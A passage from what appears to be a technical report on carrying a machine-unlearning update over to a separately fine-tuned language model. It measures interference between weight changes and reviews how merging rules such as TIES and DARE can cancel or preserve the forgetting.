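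The conflict rate usually gives little information beyond the cosine. If the pairs of entries (aᵢ, uᵢ) follow a joint normal distribution, the expected rate is arccos(cosine)/π. For a cosine of 0.06 this gives 48.1%, the rate in McClendon's two models. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) report a cosine of 0.26 and a conflict rate of about 42% between a mathematics model and a coding model. The formula predicts 41.6%. By this formula, the GLUE rates correspond to cosines of roughly 0.16 to 0.22.

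A forgetting update u made by subtraction reverses every sign in the weight change from training on the forget set. If that change conflicted with the fine-tuned model's own change a on 44% of weights, u conflicts with a on the other 56%. A conflict rate somewhat above one half is therefore normal when the skill and the forgotten material are related.

Lee, Eo and colleagues also use a coherence ratio, which compares the squared average of the changes with the average of their squares. For a and u it is

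coherence = ‖a + u‖² / (2‖a‖² + 2‖u‖²) = ½ + a·u / (‖a‖² + ‖u‖²)

Identical changes give 1, and equal and opposite changes give 0. For two changes of the same length, the ratio is (1 + cosine)/2, so the cosine of 0.26 for the mathematics and coding models gives a coherence of 0.63. If one change is much longer than the other, the ratio moves towards one half regardless of the angle between them.

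Two changes can have a coherence of one half because they are at right angles on the same weights, or because each changed weights that the other left alone. To separate these cases, the same researchers compute a cancellation ratio. For two changes a and u, it is the sum of min(|aᵢ|, |uᵢ|)² over the conflicting weights, divided by the sum of ((aᵢ − uᵢ)/2)² over all weights. The ratio is 0 if a and u change none of the same weights and 1 if they are exact opposites. It is about 0.36 for two unrelated changes of equal length with normally distributed entries.

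### Conflict weighted by importance

A raw conflict rate counts a weight that hardly affects the model as much as one on which the whole task depends. Giving each weight an importance w leads to

weighted conflict rate = (sum of w over conflicting weights) / (sum of w over all weights)

Moayedikia and Troncoso calculate importance during training. For the weight in row i and column j of a matrix, they keep a running average of

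(change in the weight)² × √(RᵢCⱼ)

where Rᵢ and Cⱼ are running averages of the squared gradients in that row and column. The square root serves as a cheap estimate of curvature.

Weighting separated GLUE pairs with similar raw rates. The rate for paraphrase detection and question answering fell from 0.44 to 0.21, so these tasks mostly agreed in sign on the weights that mattered to them. For textual entailment and grammar, it rose from 0.44 to 0.49. However, neither rate reliably predicted how much the researchers' own conflict-resolving method would gain over TIES, with correlations below 0.2 across only six pairs.

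A developer transferring forgetting could instead sum hᵢaᵢuᵢ over all weights, where hᵢ is the curvature of the forget loss for weight i. This sum is the part of the interaction that comes from individual weights, and it includes the sizes of the changes as well as their signs. However, it requires the forget set and leaves out how weights act together. It would be the wrong measure of damage to the skill, because that damage does not depend on sign alone.

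### Shared weights and shared directions

Overlap can also mean that a and u make their largest changes in the same places. Let T(a) be the k% of weights that a changes most, and T(u) the k% that u changes most. Then

overlap = (weights in both T(a) and T(u)) / (weights in T(a))

By chance alone this equals k%, so an overlap of 20% between the top fifths means nothing. The measure ignores direction altogether.

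Some researchers count every weight whose change exceeds a threshold, instead of the top k%. The result then depends on the threshold and on how the owners trained their models. McClendon found an overlap of about 65% in the two models whose cosine was at most 0.10, and attributes it to adapters placed on the same matrices. The percentage also depends on which change is used as the denominator. An RMU update confined to three layers may lie entirely within the weights that full fine-tuning changed, yet cover only a small part of them, so a developer should report the overlap as a share of each change.

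Directions can coincide even where single weights do not. A singular value decomposition writes the change to a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part responds to one direction in the layer's input and moves the output in one direction, and the parts are ordered by strength. Let the columns of Q_a and Q_u be the r strongest input directions of the two changes. Their overlap is

‖Q_aᵀQ_u‖² / r

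where the squared norm adds up the squares of all the entries. The result is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space. For random directions among d inputs it averages r/d.

Suppose the fine-tuning change a and the forgetting update u both respond only to the input direction q, but a moves the output along p and u moves it along p′, which is perpendicular to p. Their cosine is 0, but their input overlap is 1. Every skill input that activates a also activates u, which adds an unneeded component along p′ to the output.

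McClendon cites two studies as a caution about his own cosines. In one, raising the cosine between task vectors while holding each model's own performance fixed made the merged model collapse. The other found that the cosine was only weakly related to the benefit of merging, and that task vectors with a small cosine could still overlap substantially in their strongest singular directions. McClendon did not measure this overlap in his own models. The measure of this overlap also has limits. It treats the r strongest directions as equally important, depends on the choice of r, and does not check whether the skill's inputs lie in those directions.

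### Whether the weight measures predict failure

Lee, Eo and colleagues tested several of these statistics on 22 merges, each combining two to eight models. Seven merges collapsed, meaning their average accuracy on six benchmarks fell more than ten points below the base model's or their perplexity exceeded 100. The other fifteen stayed within a point of the base model's accuracy or improved on it. For each statistic, the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen collapsed merge has a higher value than a randomly chosen harmless one. A statistic with no predictive value would score 0.50.

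| Statistic | Chance of ranking the collapsed merge higher |
|---|---|
| Overall size of the changes | 1.00 |
| Size of their average | 1.00 |
| Variance between the changes | 0.98 |
| Cancellation ratio | 0.25 |
| One minus the coherence ratio | 0.08 |

Merges tended to be safer when the weight changes disagreed more. One combination of eight models had a cancellation ratio of 0.72 and matched the base model. A coding model merged with its own instruction-tuned version had a ratio of 0.013, and accuracy fell from 68.1% to 39.3%. The size of the weight changes distinguished the merges that collapsed. The researchers set a threshold on the variance measure, adjusted for merge strength, and correctly predicted 12 of 14 further outcomes before evaluating them. However, the plain size of the changes separated the collapsed merges from the rest of the 22 slightly better than the variance did.

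All seven collapsed merges used Qwen2.5 models, and five included the Qwen2.5 coding model, so the failures come from a narrow group. They were also failures in general ability. The result agrees with the quadratic formula for skill damage, but it does not show that conflict is harmless to forgetting.

### Measuring interference in a model's predictions

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measure interference in what the merged model predicts. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If two task vectors did not interact, the merged model's logits would be

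logits with the first vector + logits with the second − logits of the base

The researchers convert this sum into probabilities and measure their distance from the merged model's actual probabilities. They divide this distance by the distance between the merged model and the base to get the interaction ratio. Both distances are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which are zero for identical distributions. They average each distance over 60 prompts and 36 combinations of strengths before dividing. They first rescale all the vectors to a common length so that a vector does not look harmless just because it is short.

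In the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, a coding vector and a safety vector had an interaction ratio of 8.5% on coding prompts, while the same coding vector and a mathematics vector had a ratio of 2.5%. This difference of 6.0 percentage points grew to 7.6 on general instructions and shrank to 0.1 on mathematics prompts. The difference also appeared on coding prompts and general instructions in smaller and larger Qwen models, in Llama-3.1-8B and after full fine-tuning. The amount of interference between two vectors therefore depends on the prompts used to measure it. The near-zero difference on mathematics prompts holds only for the first token of the answer. Over whole reference answers, the difference was 1.9 points.

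Two comparisons help interpret the ratio. A random direction of the same length had a ratio of 0.1% to 0.5% with the coding vectors. Two vectors trained for the same task with different random seeds reached 9.3% on coding prompts, higher than the ratio between the coding and safety vectors. A high ratio therefore does not prove that two changes oppose each other, because adding two near-copies also moves the model further than either does alone.

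Zhu and colleagues had some success predicting interference for new pairs from the kinds of task involved. They predicted in advance which pairs would interact more, and all eight predictions were correct, although the lowest p-value this design could produce was 0.083. Summaries of the weights and of the similarity between data sets did not predict interference for the new pairs.

### How a familiar template can mask interference

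People usually test a fine-tuned model with prompts in the format it was trained on, such as a standard sentence introducing an instruction. Zhu and colleagues presented the same 60 public coding problems in three formats. With raw text, coding combined with safety scored 6.9 points higher than coding combined with mathematics. With the template used for fine-tuning, the difference was 0.3 points. With a chat template that the adapters had not been trained on, it was 12.5 points, although they had predicted that this template would also remove the difference.

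*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) traces the disappearance to the ratio's denominator. The familiar template made the merged model's output move about 13 times as far from the base model's output. The absolute interaction did not shrink, so the ratio became small only because the denominator grew. The effect also depends on the number of task vectors in the model. In that template, the ratio rose from 0.003 with two task vectors to 0.82 with six.

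Neither study tested forgetting, but the finding plausibly applies to it. A medical model's owner will probably test it in the format used for medical fine-tuning, where a strongly determines the style and content of the answer. Interference between a and u may look negligible in that format and still affect a user who pastes in the opening of a forgotten novel as raw text. The developer should run the forget test as raw text, in the descendant's own template and in a template that neither training run used. The developer should also report absolute scores with any ratio, so that readers can see when the denominator has changed.

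A low interaction ratio also does not mean that a merge is good. Zhu compared four merging methods and found that the ratio, measured against a common reference, hardly differed between them even though their performance differed greatly. Measures based on the models' internal activations ranked the methods correctly. Removing the entire non-additive part of the activations from collapsed merges did not restore performance, so the collapse came from the separate effects of each weight change.

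### A test with four models

The developer can measure the interaction with test scores instead of losses by running the same forget test and skill test on the base, the unlearned base, the descendant and the transferred model. On the forget test, the interaction is the change that u causes in the descendant's accuracy minus the change it causes in the base's. Lower accuracy means more forgetting, so a positive interaction means that the update works less well on the descendant than on the base. Zhu and colleagues use the same combination of four scores for the share of programming problems that a merged model solves.

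The following numbers are invented. The last two rows belong to a control, in which the developer adds a random update instead of u.

| Model | Forget-test accuracy (%) | Skill-test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 64 | 50 |
| Unlearned base | 30 | 49 |
| Descendant | 63 | 72 |
| Transferred model | 45 | 66 |
| Base + random update | 64 | 50 |
| Descendant + random update | 62 | 71 |

The update removes 34 points from the base but only 18 from the descendant, so the interaction is 16 points. The offset is −1, so fine-tuning alone barely changed what the model remembered. The transferred model's score of 45 is therefore due almost entirely to the update's weaker effect on the descendant. On the skill test, the update removes 6 of the 22 points the descendant had gained and lowers the base's score by only 1.

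Measuring accuracy can produce a false interaction because guessing sets a floor, which is 25% on a test with four choices per question. If fine-tuning had already lowered the descendant's score to 40%, an update that removed everything could lower it by only 15 more points, and the calculation would still give an interaction of 19. Converting the scores to log-odds, or measuring the probability of the correct answer, reduces this problem. In the invented example, the update lowers the log-odds by 1.42 in the base and 0.73 in the descendant, so it loses about half its strength in log-odds, as it does in accuracy.

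The test also needs enough questions, because the interaction combines the errors of four scores. If those errors were independent, the standard error in the example would be 9.6 points with 100 questions and 4.3 with 500. Asking all four models the same questions usually reduces the standard error. Zhu and colleagues scored 164 programming problems as solved or unsolved, and estimated that the interaction differed by 4.1 points between the two pairs of tasks, with an interval from −2.4 to 12.6. The choice of score can also reverse a comparison. McClendon's merged models completed slightly more tasks than the model trained on harder tasks, but earned less partial credit.

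The random update shows how much of each change comes from moving the weights at all. It should have the same length as u in every weight matrix, so that it does not change layers that u leaves unchanged, and its results should be averaged over several random draws. In the example, it accounts for 1 of the 18 points of forgetting in the descendant and 1 of the 6 points of lost skill. Random directions usually do very little, so this is a lenient control. A stricter one is an update of the same length, produced by the same unlearning procedure for an unrelated forget set. If that update lowers the forget score as much as u does, the transferred model has become worse at answering questions in general and has not specifically forgotten the novels.

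## What TIES and DARE do when one change is meant to forget

A plain transfer adds the full forgetting update u to the descendant's full weight change a. The merging rules TIES and DARE alter the entries of the task vectors before combining them. Both rules were designed to combine skills and were originally tested only on skills. They can also be applied to a forgetting update, but they can remove the entries that cause the forgetting.

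### How TIES combines two changes

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, blame poor merges on two kinds of interference. Small changes that one task does not need can dilute a change that another task depends on, and changes with opposite signs can cancel. The name stands for "trim, elect sign and merge". Applied to a and u, the procedure has four steps:

1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the k% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. The default k is 20. Below, aᵢ and uᵢ are the entries after trimming.
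2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, take the sign of aᵢ + uᵢ.
3. **Take the disjoint mean.** Let mᵢ be the average of the non-zero entries among aᵢ and uᵢ that have the elected sign.
4. **Scale.** Set the merged weights to θ0 + λm.

The λ in the last step multiplies the whole merged vector, including what is left of a, whereas in a plain transfer, θ0 + a + λu, it multiplies only the forgetting update u.

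When TIES merges many task vectors, several of them can outweigh a single dissenting one. With only two, the elected sign is simply the sign of the larger entry. For λ = 1, this gives the following results at a single weight:

| Entries at this weight | Merged change | Movement from the descendant's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite signs, a larger | aᵢ | 0 |
| Opposite signs, u larger | uᵢ | uᵢ − aᵢ |
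| Same sign | (aᵢ + uᵢ)/2 | (uᵢ − aᵢ)/2 |
| Only u non-zero | uᵢ | uᵢ |
| Only a non-zero | aᵢ | 0 |

The last column assumes that trimming has not altered aᵢ. Plain addition moves the weight by uᵢ in every row, but TIES does so only where fine-tuning left the weight unchanged. Where aᵢ is larger in magnitude than uᵢ and has the opposite sign, the forgetting update has no effect. Where aᵢ is larger and has the same sign, TIES averages the two. The average is closer to zero than aᵢ, so the descendant's weight moves in the opposite direction to uᵢ.

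How much a weight changed is also a doubtful basis for choosing between preserving a skill and preserving a deletion, because it depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps, which the fine-tuned model's owner and the developer chose separately. A long fine-tuning run can therefore override the forgetting even at weights that hardly matter to the skill.

### TIES in the four-weight example

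In the worked example, a is (0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.1) and u is (−0.6, −0.3, 0.5, 0). Without trimming, TIES elects the signs plus, minus, plus and plus. It discards the −0.6 at the first weight, averages −0.4 and −0.3 at the second, and keeps the only non-zero entry at each of the other two. The table compares this result with plain addition and with two levels of trimming. Lower memory scores mean more forgetting, and the descendant itself scores 0.8.

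| Rule | Weights | Rise in skill loss | Memory score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | (0.2, −0.7, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.405 | −0.3 |
| TIES, no trimming | (0.8, −0.35, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.00125 | 0.3 |
| TIES, largest half kept | (0.8, −0.4, 0.5, 0) | 0.005 | 0.3 |
| TIES, largest quarter kept | (0.8, 0, 0, 0) | 0.085 | 0.8 |

Without trimming, TIES almost eliminates the damage to the skill, but it lowers the memory score by only 0.5 instead of 1.1. All of that reduction comes from the third weight, which fine-tuning had not changed. Trimming to the largest quarter leaves u with only one entry, −0.6. The sign election then deletes that entry, so the memory score does not fall at all, and the merged model still loses some of its skill.

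TIES does well on the skill here partly because of how the example is built. The third weight has no effect on the skill, so fine-tuning left it at zero. In a real model, fine-tuning may also leave a weight alone because the base already had it at the right value, and an unopposed change to that weight can harm the skill. If the third weight had a curvature of 4 and its best value were zero, TIES would still move it by the full 0.5 and raise the skill loss by another 0.5.

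Raising λ does not recover the lost forgetting. The merged vector has a memory score of 0.3, so the scaled model has a score of 0.3λ, which is positive for every positive λ. The developer could multiply u by a constant before merging, but the result changes abruptly at a factor of 4/3. Just below that factor, the first weight still comes from a, the memory score is about 0.13, and the skill is almost intact. Just above it, the first weight comes from u and switches from 0.8 to −0.8. The memory score falls to about −1.47, and the skill loss rises by 2.56, more than three times what fine-tuning had gained.

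Across billions of weights such jumps average out, but TIES can still do more damage to the skill than the forgetting requires. Suppose that a and u are unrelated and equally long, that their entries are normally distributed, that every weight matters equally to the skill, and that forgetting is proportional to the distance moved along u. Untrimmed TIES then achieves about 66% of the forgetting of full-strength plain addition and causes about 91% of its skill damage, largely because TIES deletes a wherever an opposing u is larger. Plain addition with λ = 0.66 would forget as much as TIES and cause only about 44% of the full-strength damage. Real curvatures are very unequal, so these figures are not a forecast, but they show that resolving sign conflicts can do worse than adding a weaker update.

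### The evidence for TIES

Yadav and colleagues ran their main analyses on eleven language tasks, using versions of T0-3B fine-tuned with (IA)³, which trains only small vectors that rescale the model's activations. They justified trimming by showing that keeping the largest 20% of each task vector and resetting the rest gave about the same average performance as using the whole vector.

They then tested how much the signs matter by reversing the sign of each of the largest 20% or 30% of entries in each task vector with some probability. Performance fell steadily as that probability rose, and collapsed when they reversed all of these signs. Reversing the signs of the remaining entries had little effect. The test shows that a task vector depends on the signs of its own large entries. This is a reason for caution with a forgetting update, because sign election deletes large entries of u wherever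 a has larger entries of the opposite sign.

To test an oracle, the researchers trained one model on all eleven tasks together and used the signs of its weight changes in place of the elected signs. The merged model's average score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, which closed most of the gap to the jointly trained model's 73.1. But finding those signs required the joint training that merging is supposed to avoid, and estimating them from only 32 examples per task raised the score to 67.7 at best. For a transfer, the oracle signs would come from a descendant to which the developer had already applied unlearning directly, which would make the transfer unnecessary.

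Removing one step at a time gave these validation scores, for full fine-tuning of T5-base and for the (IA)³ models:

| Version of TIES | T5-base | (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 74.5 | 70.7 |
| No trimming | 73.0 | 70.6 |
| No sign election | 73.1 | 69.6 |
| Zeros included in the mean | 72.6 | 67.5 |
| λ fixed at 1 | 72.0 | 65.5 |

Sign election contributed about one point in each case. Tuning the strength, λ, contributed 2.5 and 5.2 points, so it mattered more than how conflicts were handled.

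TIES also had its largest advantage in merges of many models. On eight image tasks with CLIP ViT-B/32, it reached 73.6% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for plain task arithmetic, with both tuned on validation data. When Yadav and colleagues merged models for only two tasks, both methods kept nearly all of the separate models' accuracy. A transfer also merges exactly two changes, and in their two-task experiments TIES had almost no room to improve on task arithmetic.

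Sign conflicts are common even between models fine-tuned for the same task. Ten such public BERT models conflicted about as often as models fine-tuned for different tasks. The researchers suspect that a large network has many ways to learn a task, so separate runs move the same weights in different directions. TIES still discards one of the two changes wherever a and u have opposite signs.

### How DARE thins out a change

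DARE, short for "drop and rescale", ignores signs and sizes. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and divide the survivors by 1 − p. For the forgetting update, each new entry ũᵢ is

- 0, with probability p
- uᵢ/(1 − p), with probability 1 − p

The average of ũᵢ is uᵢ. A linear layer's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, so its average output also stays the same. A developer can then add the thinned vectors or merge them with another rule, such as TIES.

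Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the weight changes from fine-tuning in most of the models they tested without much loss in performance. WizardMath-70B, a mathematics model with 70 billion weights, still worked well after they dropped 99%, but its versions with 7 and 13 billion weights did not. Rescaling the remaining changes was essential. When they dropped 90% of the changes from the 7-billion-weight version, the activations in each layer had a cosine similarity to the originals above 0.95 with rescaling and about 0.68 without it.

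How much dropping a model tolerates depends on the size of the changes. In the models that survived, fine-tuning had moved most weights by less than 0.002. Many of WizardCoder-Python-13B's changes exceeded 0.01 when measured from Llama 2, because an intermediate model, Code Llama, had trained on another 500 billion tokens. Dropping only 10% of the changes from Llama 2 reduced the share of HumanEval programming problems the model solved from 63.41% to zero. A developer who wants to use DARE on a forgetting update should therefore check the size of its entries first. Thinning a descendant's own changes will probably work badly if the descendant went through long further pretraining.

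### Why DARE can keep the forgetting and still harm the skill

In the four-weight example, applying DARE to u with p = 0.5 doubles each non-zero entry or deletes it. The four possible fates of the first and third entries give these outcomes when the developer adds the result to the descendant:

| Surviving entries | Memory score | Average rise in skill loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.8 | 0.09 |
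| Third only | −0.2 | 0.09 |
| First only | −0.4 | 1.53 |
| Both | −1.4 | 1.53 |

(The 0.09 is the second entry's damage, averaged over whether it survives.) The four outcomes are equally likely. Their average memory score is −0.3, the same as under plain addition, so DARE preserves the forgetting on average. But the average rise in skill loss is 0.81, twice the 0.405 of plain addition. Doubling an entry quadruples its damage, and this happens half the time, so the average damage doubles. If the developer also thins a, as the published procedure does, the expected rise reaches 1.535.

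For a general quadratic skill loss, thinning u gives an expected damage of

½uᵀH_S u + ½ · p/(1 − p) · (h₁u₁² + h₂u₂² + …)

where hᵢ is the curvature of the skill loss along weight i, the i-th diagonal entry of the Hessian H_S. The first term is the damage from plain addition at λ = 1. The second is the cost of the randomness. It grows with the square of the changes, so entries fifteen times as large cost 225 times as much, which fits the abrupt failure of WizardCoder.

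In a large network, the second term can be small compared with the first. Suppose 4,096 weights feed one unit and their changes all shift its output by the same amount in the same direction. With p = 0.9, the thinned change has a typical random error of about 5% of the total, because the gains and losses from independent draws mostly cancel. With a single weight, the error would be 300%. The random part is also spread over all directions in weight space, and a trained network is insensitive to most of them. Neither effect helps in an example with four weights.

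The averaging works less well when an update is harmless only because its entries cancel. In the earlier two-weight unit, whose input is (1, 1), an update of (0.5, −0.5) does not affect the output. DARE with p = 0.5 keeps exactly one of the two entries half the time, and the output then shifts by 1. K-FADE's curvature-based updates may depend on many such cancellations, which random dropping would disturb, so DARE could damage a K-FADE update more than an update made by simple subtraction.

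DARE also does not reduce the collision on average. If the developer thins a and u independently, the expected value of ãᵀH_F ũ, the term behind the interaction in forgetting, is still aᵀH_F u, because fewer weights carry both changes but the surviving changes are larger. Within the quadratic approximation, DARE followed by addition therefore only adds noise to the interaction. Any benefit has to come from effects that the approximation misses, a favorable random draw, or the merging rule that follows.

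The published merges fit this interpretation fairly well. Yu and colleagues combined models fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B for following instructions, mathematics and code. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the mathematics model alone scored 64.22. On HumanEval, the instruction model scored 36.59 and the coding model 23.78.

| Models merged | Test | Addition | DARE, then addition | TIES | DARE, then TIES |
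|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions + mathematics | GSM8K | 66.34 | 66.26 | 15.77 | 36.16 |
| Instructions + code | HumanEval | 31.70 | 35.98 | 0.0 | 18.29 |
| Mathematics + code | GSM8K | 64.67 | 65.05 | 63.23 | 64.82 |

Applying DARE before adding the weight changes made little difference on GSM8K and gave a moderate gain on HumanEval. In two of these two-model merges, TIES nearly destroyed an ability that plain addition preserved. The merge of the instruction and mathematics models could still follow instructions but lost most of its mathematical ability, much as one would expect if one model's changes overrode the other's.

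Yu and colleagues attribute the benefit of applying DARE before TIES to trimming, since TIES can then discard entries that are already zero. Sign election could also explain the benefit. If DARE drops 90% of each vector independently, a surviving entry of u has only a 10% chance of overlapping with a surviving entry of a, so TIES would discard few entries of u for conflicting with a. The same effect might protect a forgetting update from TIES, but it would add noise. None of these experiments included a vector meant to remove behaviour, so they don't show whether the protection would outweigh the noise.

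### The dispute over why DARE works

Yu and colleagues say DARE works because it preserves the average of each layer's output. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, argue that random dropping is sufficient but not necessary for this kind of robustness. They approximate the change in loss by multiplying the edit to each weight by the gradient at that weight, then summing the products. DARE deletes some changes and enlarges others without regard to these products, so the sum is near zero.

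To test this, they replaced deletion with a milder edit, which multiplies the selected changes by a number k and the others by (1 − kp)/(1 − p). They applied it to Llama 3 8B Instruct and measured accuracy on GSM8K. With random selection, accuracy was between 75.36% and 76.35% for values of k from 0.5 to 1.5. When they selected every negative change, it was still between 74.15% and 76.04%. But when they selected changes by the sign of the change multiplied by the gradient, accuracy fell to 26.76% at k = 0.9 and to almost zero at every other value. Even a small edit therefore destroys accuracy if it consistently favours the changes that push the loss in one direction.

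The random selection is independent of the gradient at the old weights. The later gradients on the path to the new weights depend on which weights have moved, but the theory treats them as independent of the selection too. This dependence produces the noise term in the formula above, so the expected change in loss is small but not zero when the weight changes are small.

Negative values of k reverse the selected changes. With k = −1 and p = 0.2, the edit reverses a random fifth of the changes and multiplies the others by 1.5. Tang and colleagues found that models could still work after such reversals, and argued that this challenges the belief that individual signs are critical. The result is compatible with the sign-flip test of Yadav and colleagues, who reversed the largest changes and did not enlarge the others to compensate. The two experiments suggest that a task vector's combined effect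 matters more than the sign of any one entry.

DARE selects entries of the forgetting update u at random, so the entries it keeps can approximate the full update. TIES selects entries by comparing them with a, the fine-tuned model's own weight changes. If the fine-tuned skill and the unwanted knowledge use related features, the entries of u that a opposes may be the ones that cause the forgetting, and enlarging the other entries will not replace them.

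### Later tests in larger models

*TIES-Merging* used models with at most a few billion weights. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) reports 384 merges of Google's PaLM-2 models with 1 to 64 billion weights, each combining two to eight fully fine-tuned versions. At 64 billion weights, with an instruction-tuned base, simple averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE followed by TIES performed about equally well. The researchers suggest that models this large have so much spare capacity that resolving interference no longer matters much. The quality of the base mattered more. When eight versions of the 8-billion-weight model were merged with task arithmetic, the result kept 39% of the separate models' performance with the ordinary base and 86% with the instruction-tuned one.

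Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and merged them in random groups. Across 16 benchmarks, only task arithmetic reliably improved on the base model and on the best single version, usually by less than one percentage point. TIES stayed close to the base model, which was almost inevitable because only the largest 10% of changes were kept and λ was set to 0.1. The study therefore shows that TIES brings little gain at cautious settings, but it is weaker evidence on whether stronger settings would preserve a specialized skill.

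A harsher result concerns exactly such a skill. Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Souper-Model*, merged three 8-billion-weight models that specialize in calling software tools:

| Model | Tool use (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | LongBench (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three separate models | 67.8–72.4 | 33.1–34.2 | 22.7–30.9 | 53.3–54.2 |
| TIES | 43.8 | 8.5 | 5.9 | 55.0 |
| DARE, then addition | 44.4 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 54.8 |
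| Weighted average | 76.5 | 38.9 | 24.7 | 54.3 |

MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, and LongBench tests the use of long documents. The comparison favours the weighted average because Maiti and colleagues chose its weights by searching for the best scores on the tool-use benchmark. But that does not explain why TIES and DARE fell so far below all three original models. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, did not show the collapse at all, so a developer who checked a descendant only with a test of that kind would have approved a badly damaged model.

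*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that TIES and task arithmetic retain skills well on many language tasks, most consistently when the tasks are related. But the larger studies give no general reason to prefer TIES or DARE to addition, and a transfer is harder when the tasks are related, as the earlier theorem on aligned tasks indicated.

### Merging unlearned models with each other

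Two groups have used TIES on weight changes that remove behaviour. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry to a public contest on deleting sensitive documents and invented personal details from OLMo-7B, an open language model. The team trained two adapters with NPO and two retain-set losses, using different settings so that one forgot too much and the other too little, and then merged them with TIES.

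The contest combined three scores: success at forgetting and retaining the right material, general knowledge, and resistance to a membership inference attack, which uses the model's loss to guess whether a text was in its training data. The attack is scored by the area under a curve, and the ideal is 0.5, which means it does no better than chance. In the team's own tests, the attack scored 0.022 and 0.818 on the two models and 0.501 on the merged model. The merged model's overall score was 0.806, compared with 0.481 and 0.504 for the two models. The attack score accounted for nearly all of the gain over the first model and about 70% of the gain over the second, because the two models had missed 0.5 in opposite directions and the merged model landed between them. The rest of the gain over the second model came from better forgetting and retention.

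TIES did much better here than the alternatives. Ordinary linear merging reached 0.244 overall, DARE with linear merging 0.440, and DARE with TIES 0.561. The best setting kept 80% of the entries, far more than the usual 20%. Xu and colleagues think heavier trimming removed changes the model needed to retain knowledge.

This balance did not hold on the organizers' hidden data. The system ranked second of 26 teams, but its attack score, rescaled so that 1 is ideal, was 0.048, compared with 0.997 in the team's own tests. Despite its good overall score, the merged model also had widespread damage. It answered many questions, including one about which city the Eiffel Tower is in, with an endless string of sixes, and its score on 50 simple general-knowledge questions fell from 0.88 before unlearning to 0.35.

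The second group, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), worked with image generators. Their paper, *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, covers unlearning requests that arrive one after another, such as requests to remove twelve artistic styles from Stable Diffusion. Unlearning each style on top of the last soon ruined the model's other abilities, as its weights drifted further from their original values. The researchers instead unlearned each style separately from the original model and merged the results with TIES. Of the general-purpose remedies they tried, this preserved the other abilities best overall. Styles similar to the deleted ones still degraded more than unrelated objects did.

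In both studies, every vector in the merge was a forgetting update, so when two of them conflict, whichever one TIES keeps still removes something. The image study also suggests that such updates may agree unusually often. One of its unlearning methods replaces each unwanted concept with a harmless "anchor" concept, and different deletions that shared an anchor produced highly correlated weight changes. The weight changes behind a fine-tuned skill have no such reason to agree with u. Neither study merged a forgetting update with a separately fine-tuned descendant, or measured whether a specialized skill survived the merge.

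In the image study, Lee, Mai and colleagues moved gradually from the original weights to the unlearned ones. For many concepts, the model kept generating the unwanted subject almost perfectly over most of the distance, then abruptly stopped. If forgetting in language models has a similar threshold, a rule that removes a third of u may leave all of the forgetting or none of it, rather than two thirds, depending on which side of the threshold the merged model falls.

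## Whether the descendant's changes cancel the forgetting

McKinney and colleagues ran the closest published test of the developer's plan. They added forgetting updates from K-FADE, RMU and ELM to fine-tuned copies of Zephyr-7B and compared how well the resulting models still answered the WMDP biology questions. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) trains a model to give harmless, coherent responses on the unwanted topic and penalizes changes to its output on other topics.

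The three updates lower the base model's accuracy by about the same amount, from 64.3% to between 29.8% and 30.4%. A large difference between them after fine-tuning would therefore reflect how well each update works when the weights have changed.

### How K-FADE computes its update

At each step, K-FADE takes the gradient g of the forget loss and computes

r = (G + dI)⁻¹g

where G is the curvature matrix for the retain set, I is the identity matrix, and d is a small damping constant that keeps the inversion numerically stable. It then changes the weights by

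δ = αr / √(g·r)

Substituting δ into the earlier estimate ½δᵀGδ shows that the predicted change in retain-set output is at most α²/2, however large the gradient is. The developer can therefore use the same α for several steps.

McKinney and colleagues took four steps for biology with α at 0.002, each on a different part of the forget set. Their retain set was 4,000 passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They recomputed G before every step because curvature changes as the weights move. They took four more steps for computer security, and the update u is the sum of all eight.

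The forget loss was log[(1 − p)/p], where p is the probability of the correct next token. The usual loss, −log p, has almost no gradient when p is close to 1, so training on the text the model knows best would hardly change the weights at first. The forget loss keeps its full gradient there.

### Adding the update after fine-tuning

The 200-step fine-tuning runs that restored most of the hazardous knowledge used eight texts per step and could change every weight. One run used Wikitext, another used harmless virology and biology papers, and a third used a small part of the forget set. K-FADE resisted fine-tuning on Wikitext better than the other two methods did, but not fine-tuning on the biology papers.

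Adding the updates to the fine-tuned models lowered their accuracy again, even in models that had just trained on forget-set text. The K-FADE update restored the most forgetting. McKinney and colleagues show this result in a bar chart but give no accuracies in the text, so it is best read as a ranking.

The ranking does not show why K-FADE did best. Its curvature correction may have kept u away from directions that fine-tuning changes. But K-FADE takes its longest steps where the retain-set loss is flat, so its update may simply be longer than the others, and the paper does not compare their lengths. The experiment had no random update as a control. The transferred models were also not tested on general knowledge, so it is unclear how much of the fall in accuracy was specific to hazardous biology.

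The descendants were also only lightly fine-tuned. Training on 1,600 short texts at a low learning rate probably changes the weights much less than a company's full fine-tuning on clinical notes would. The interaction between the descendant's change a and the forgetting update u grows with the size of a, so a heavily trained descendant could weaken the update more.

### One addition or two

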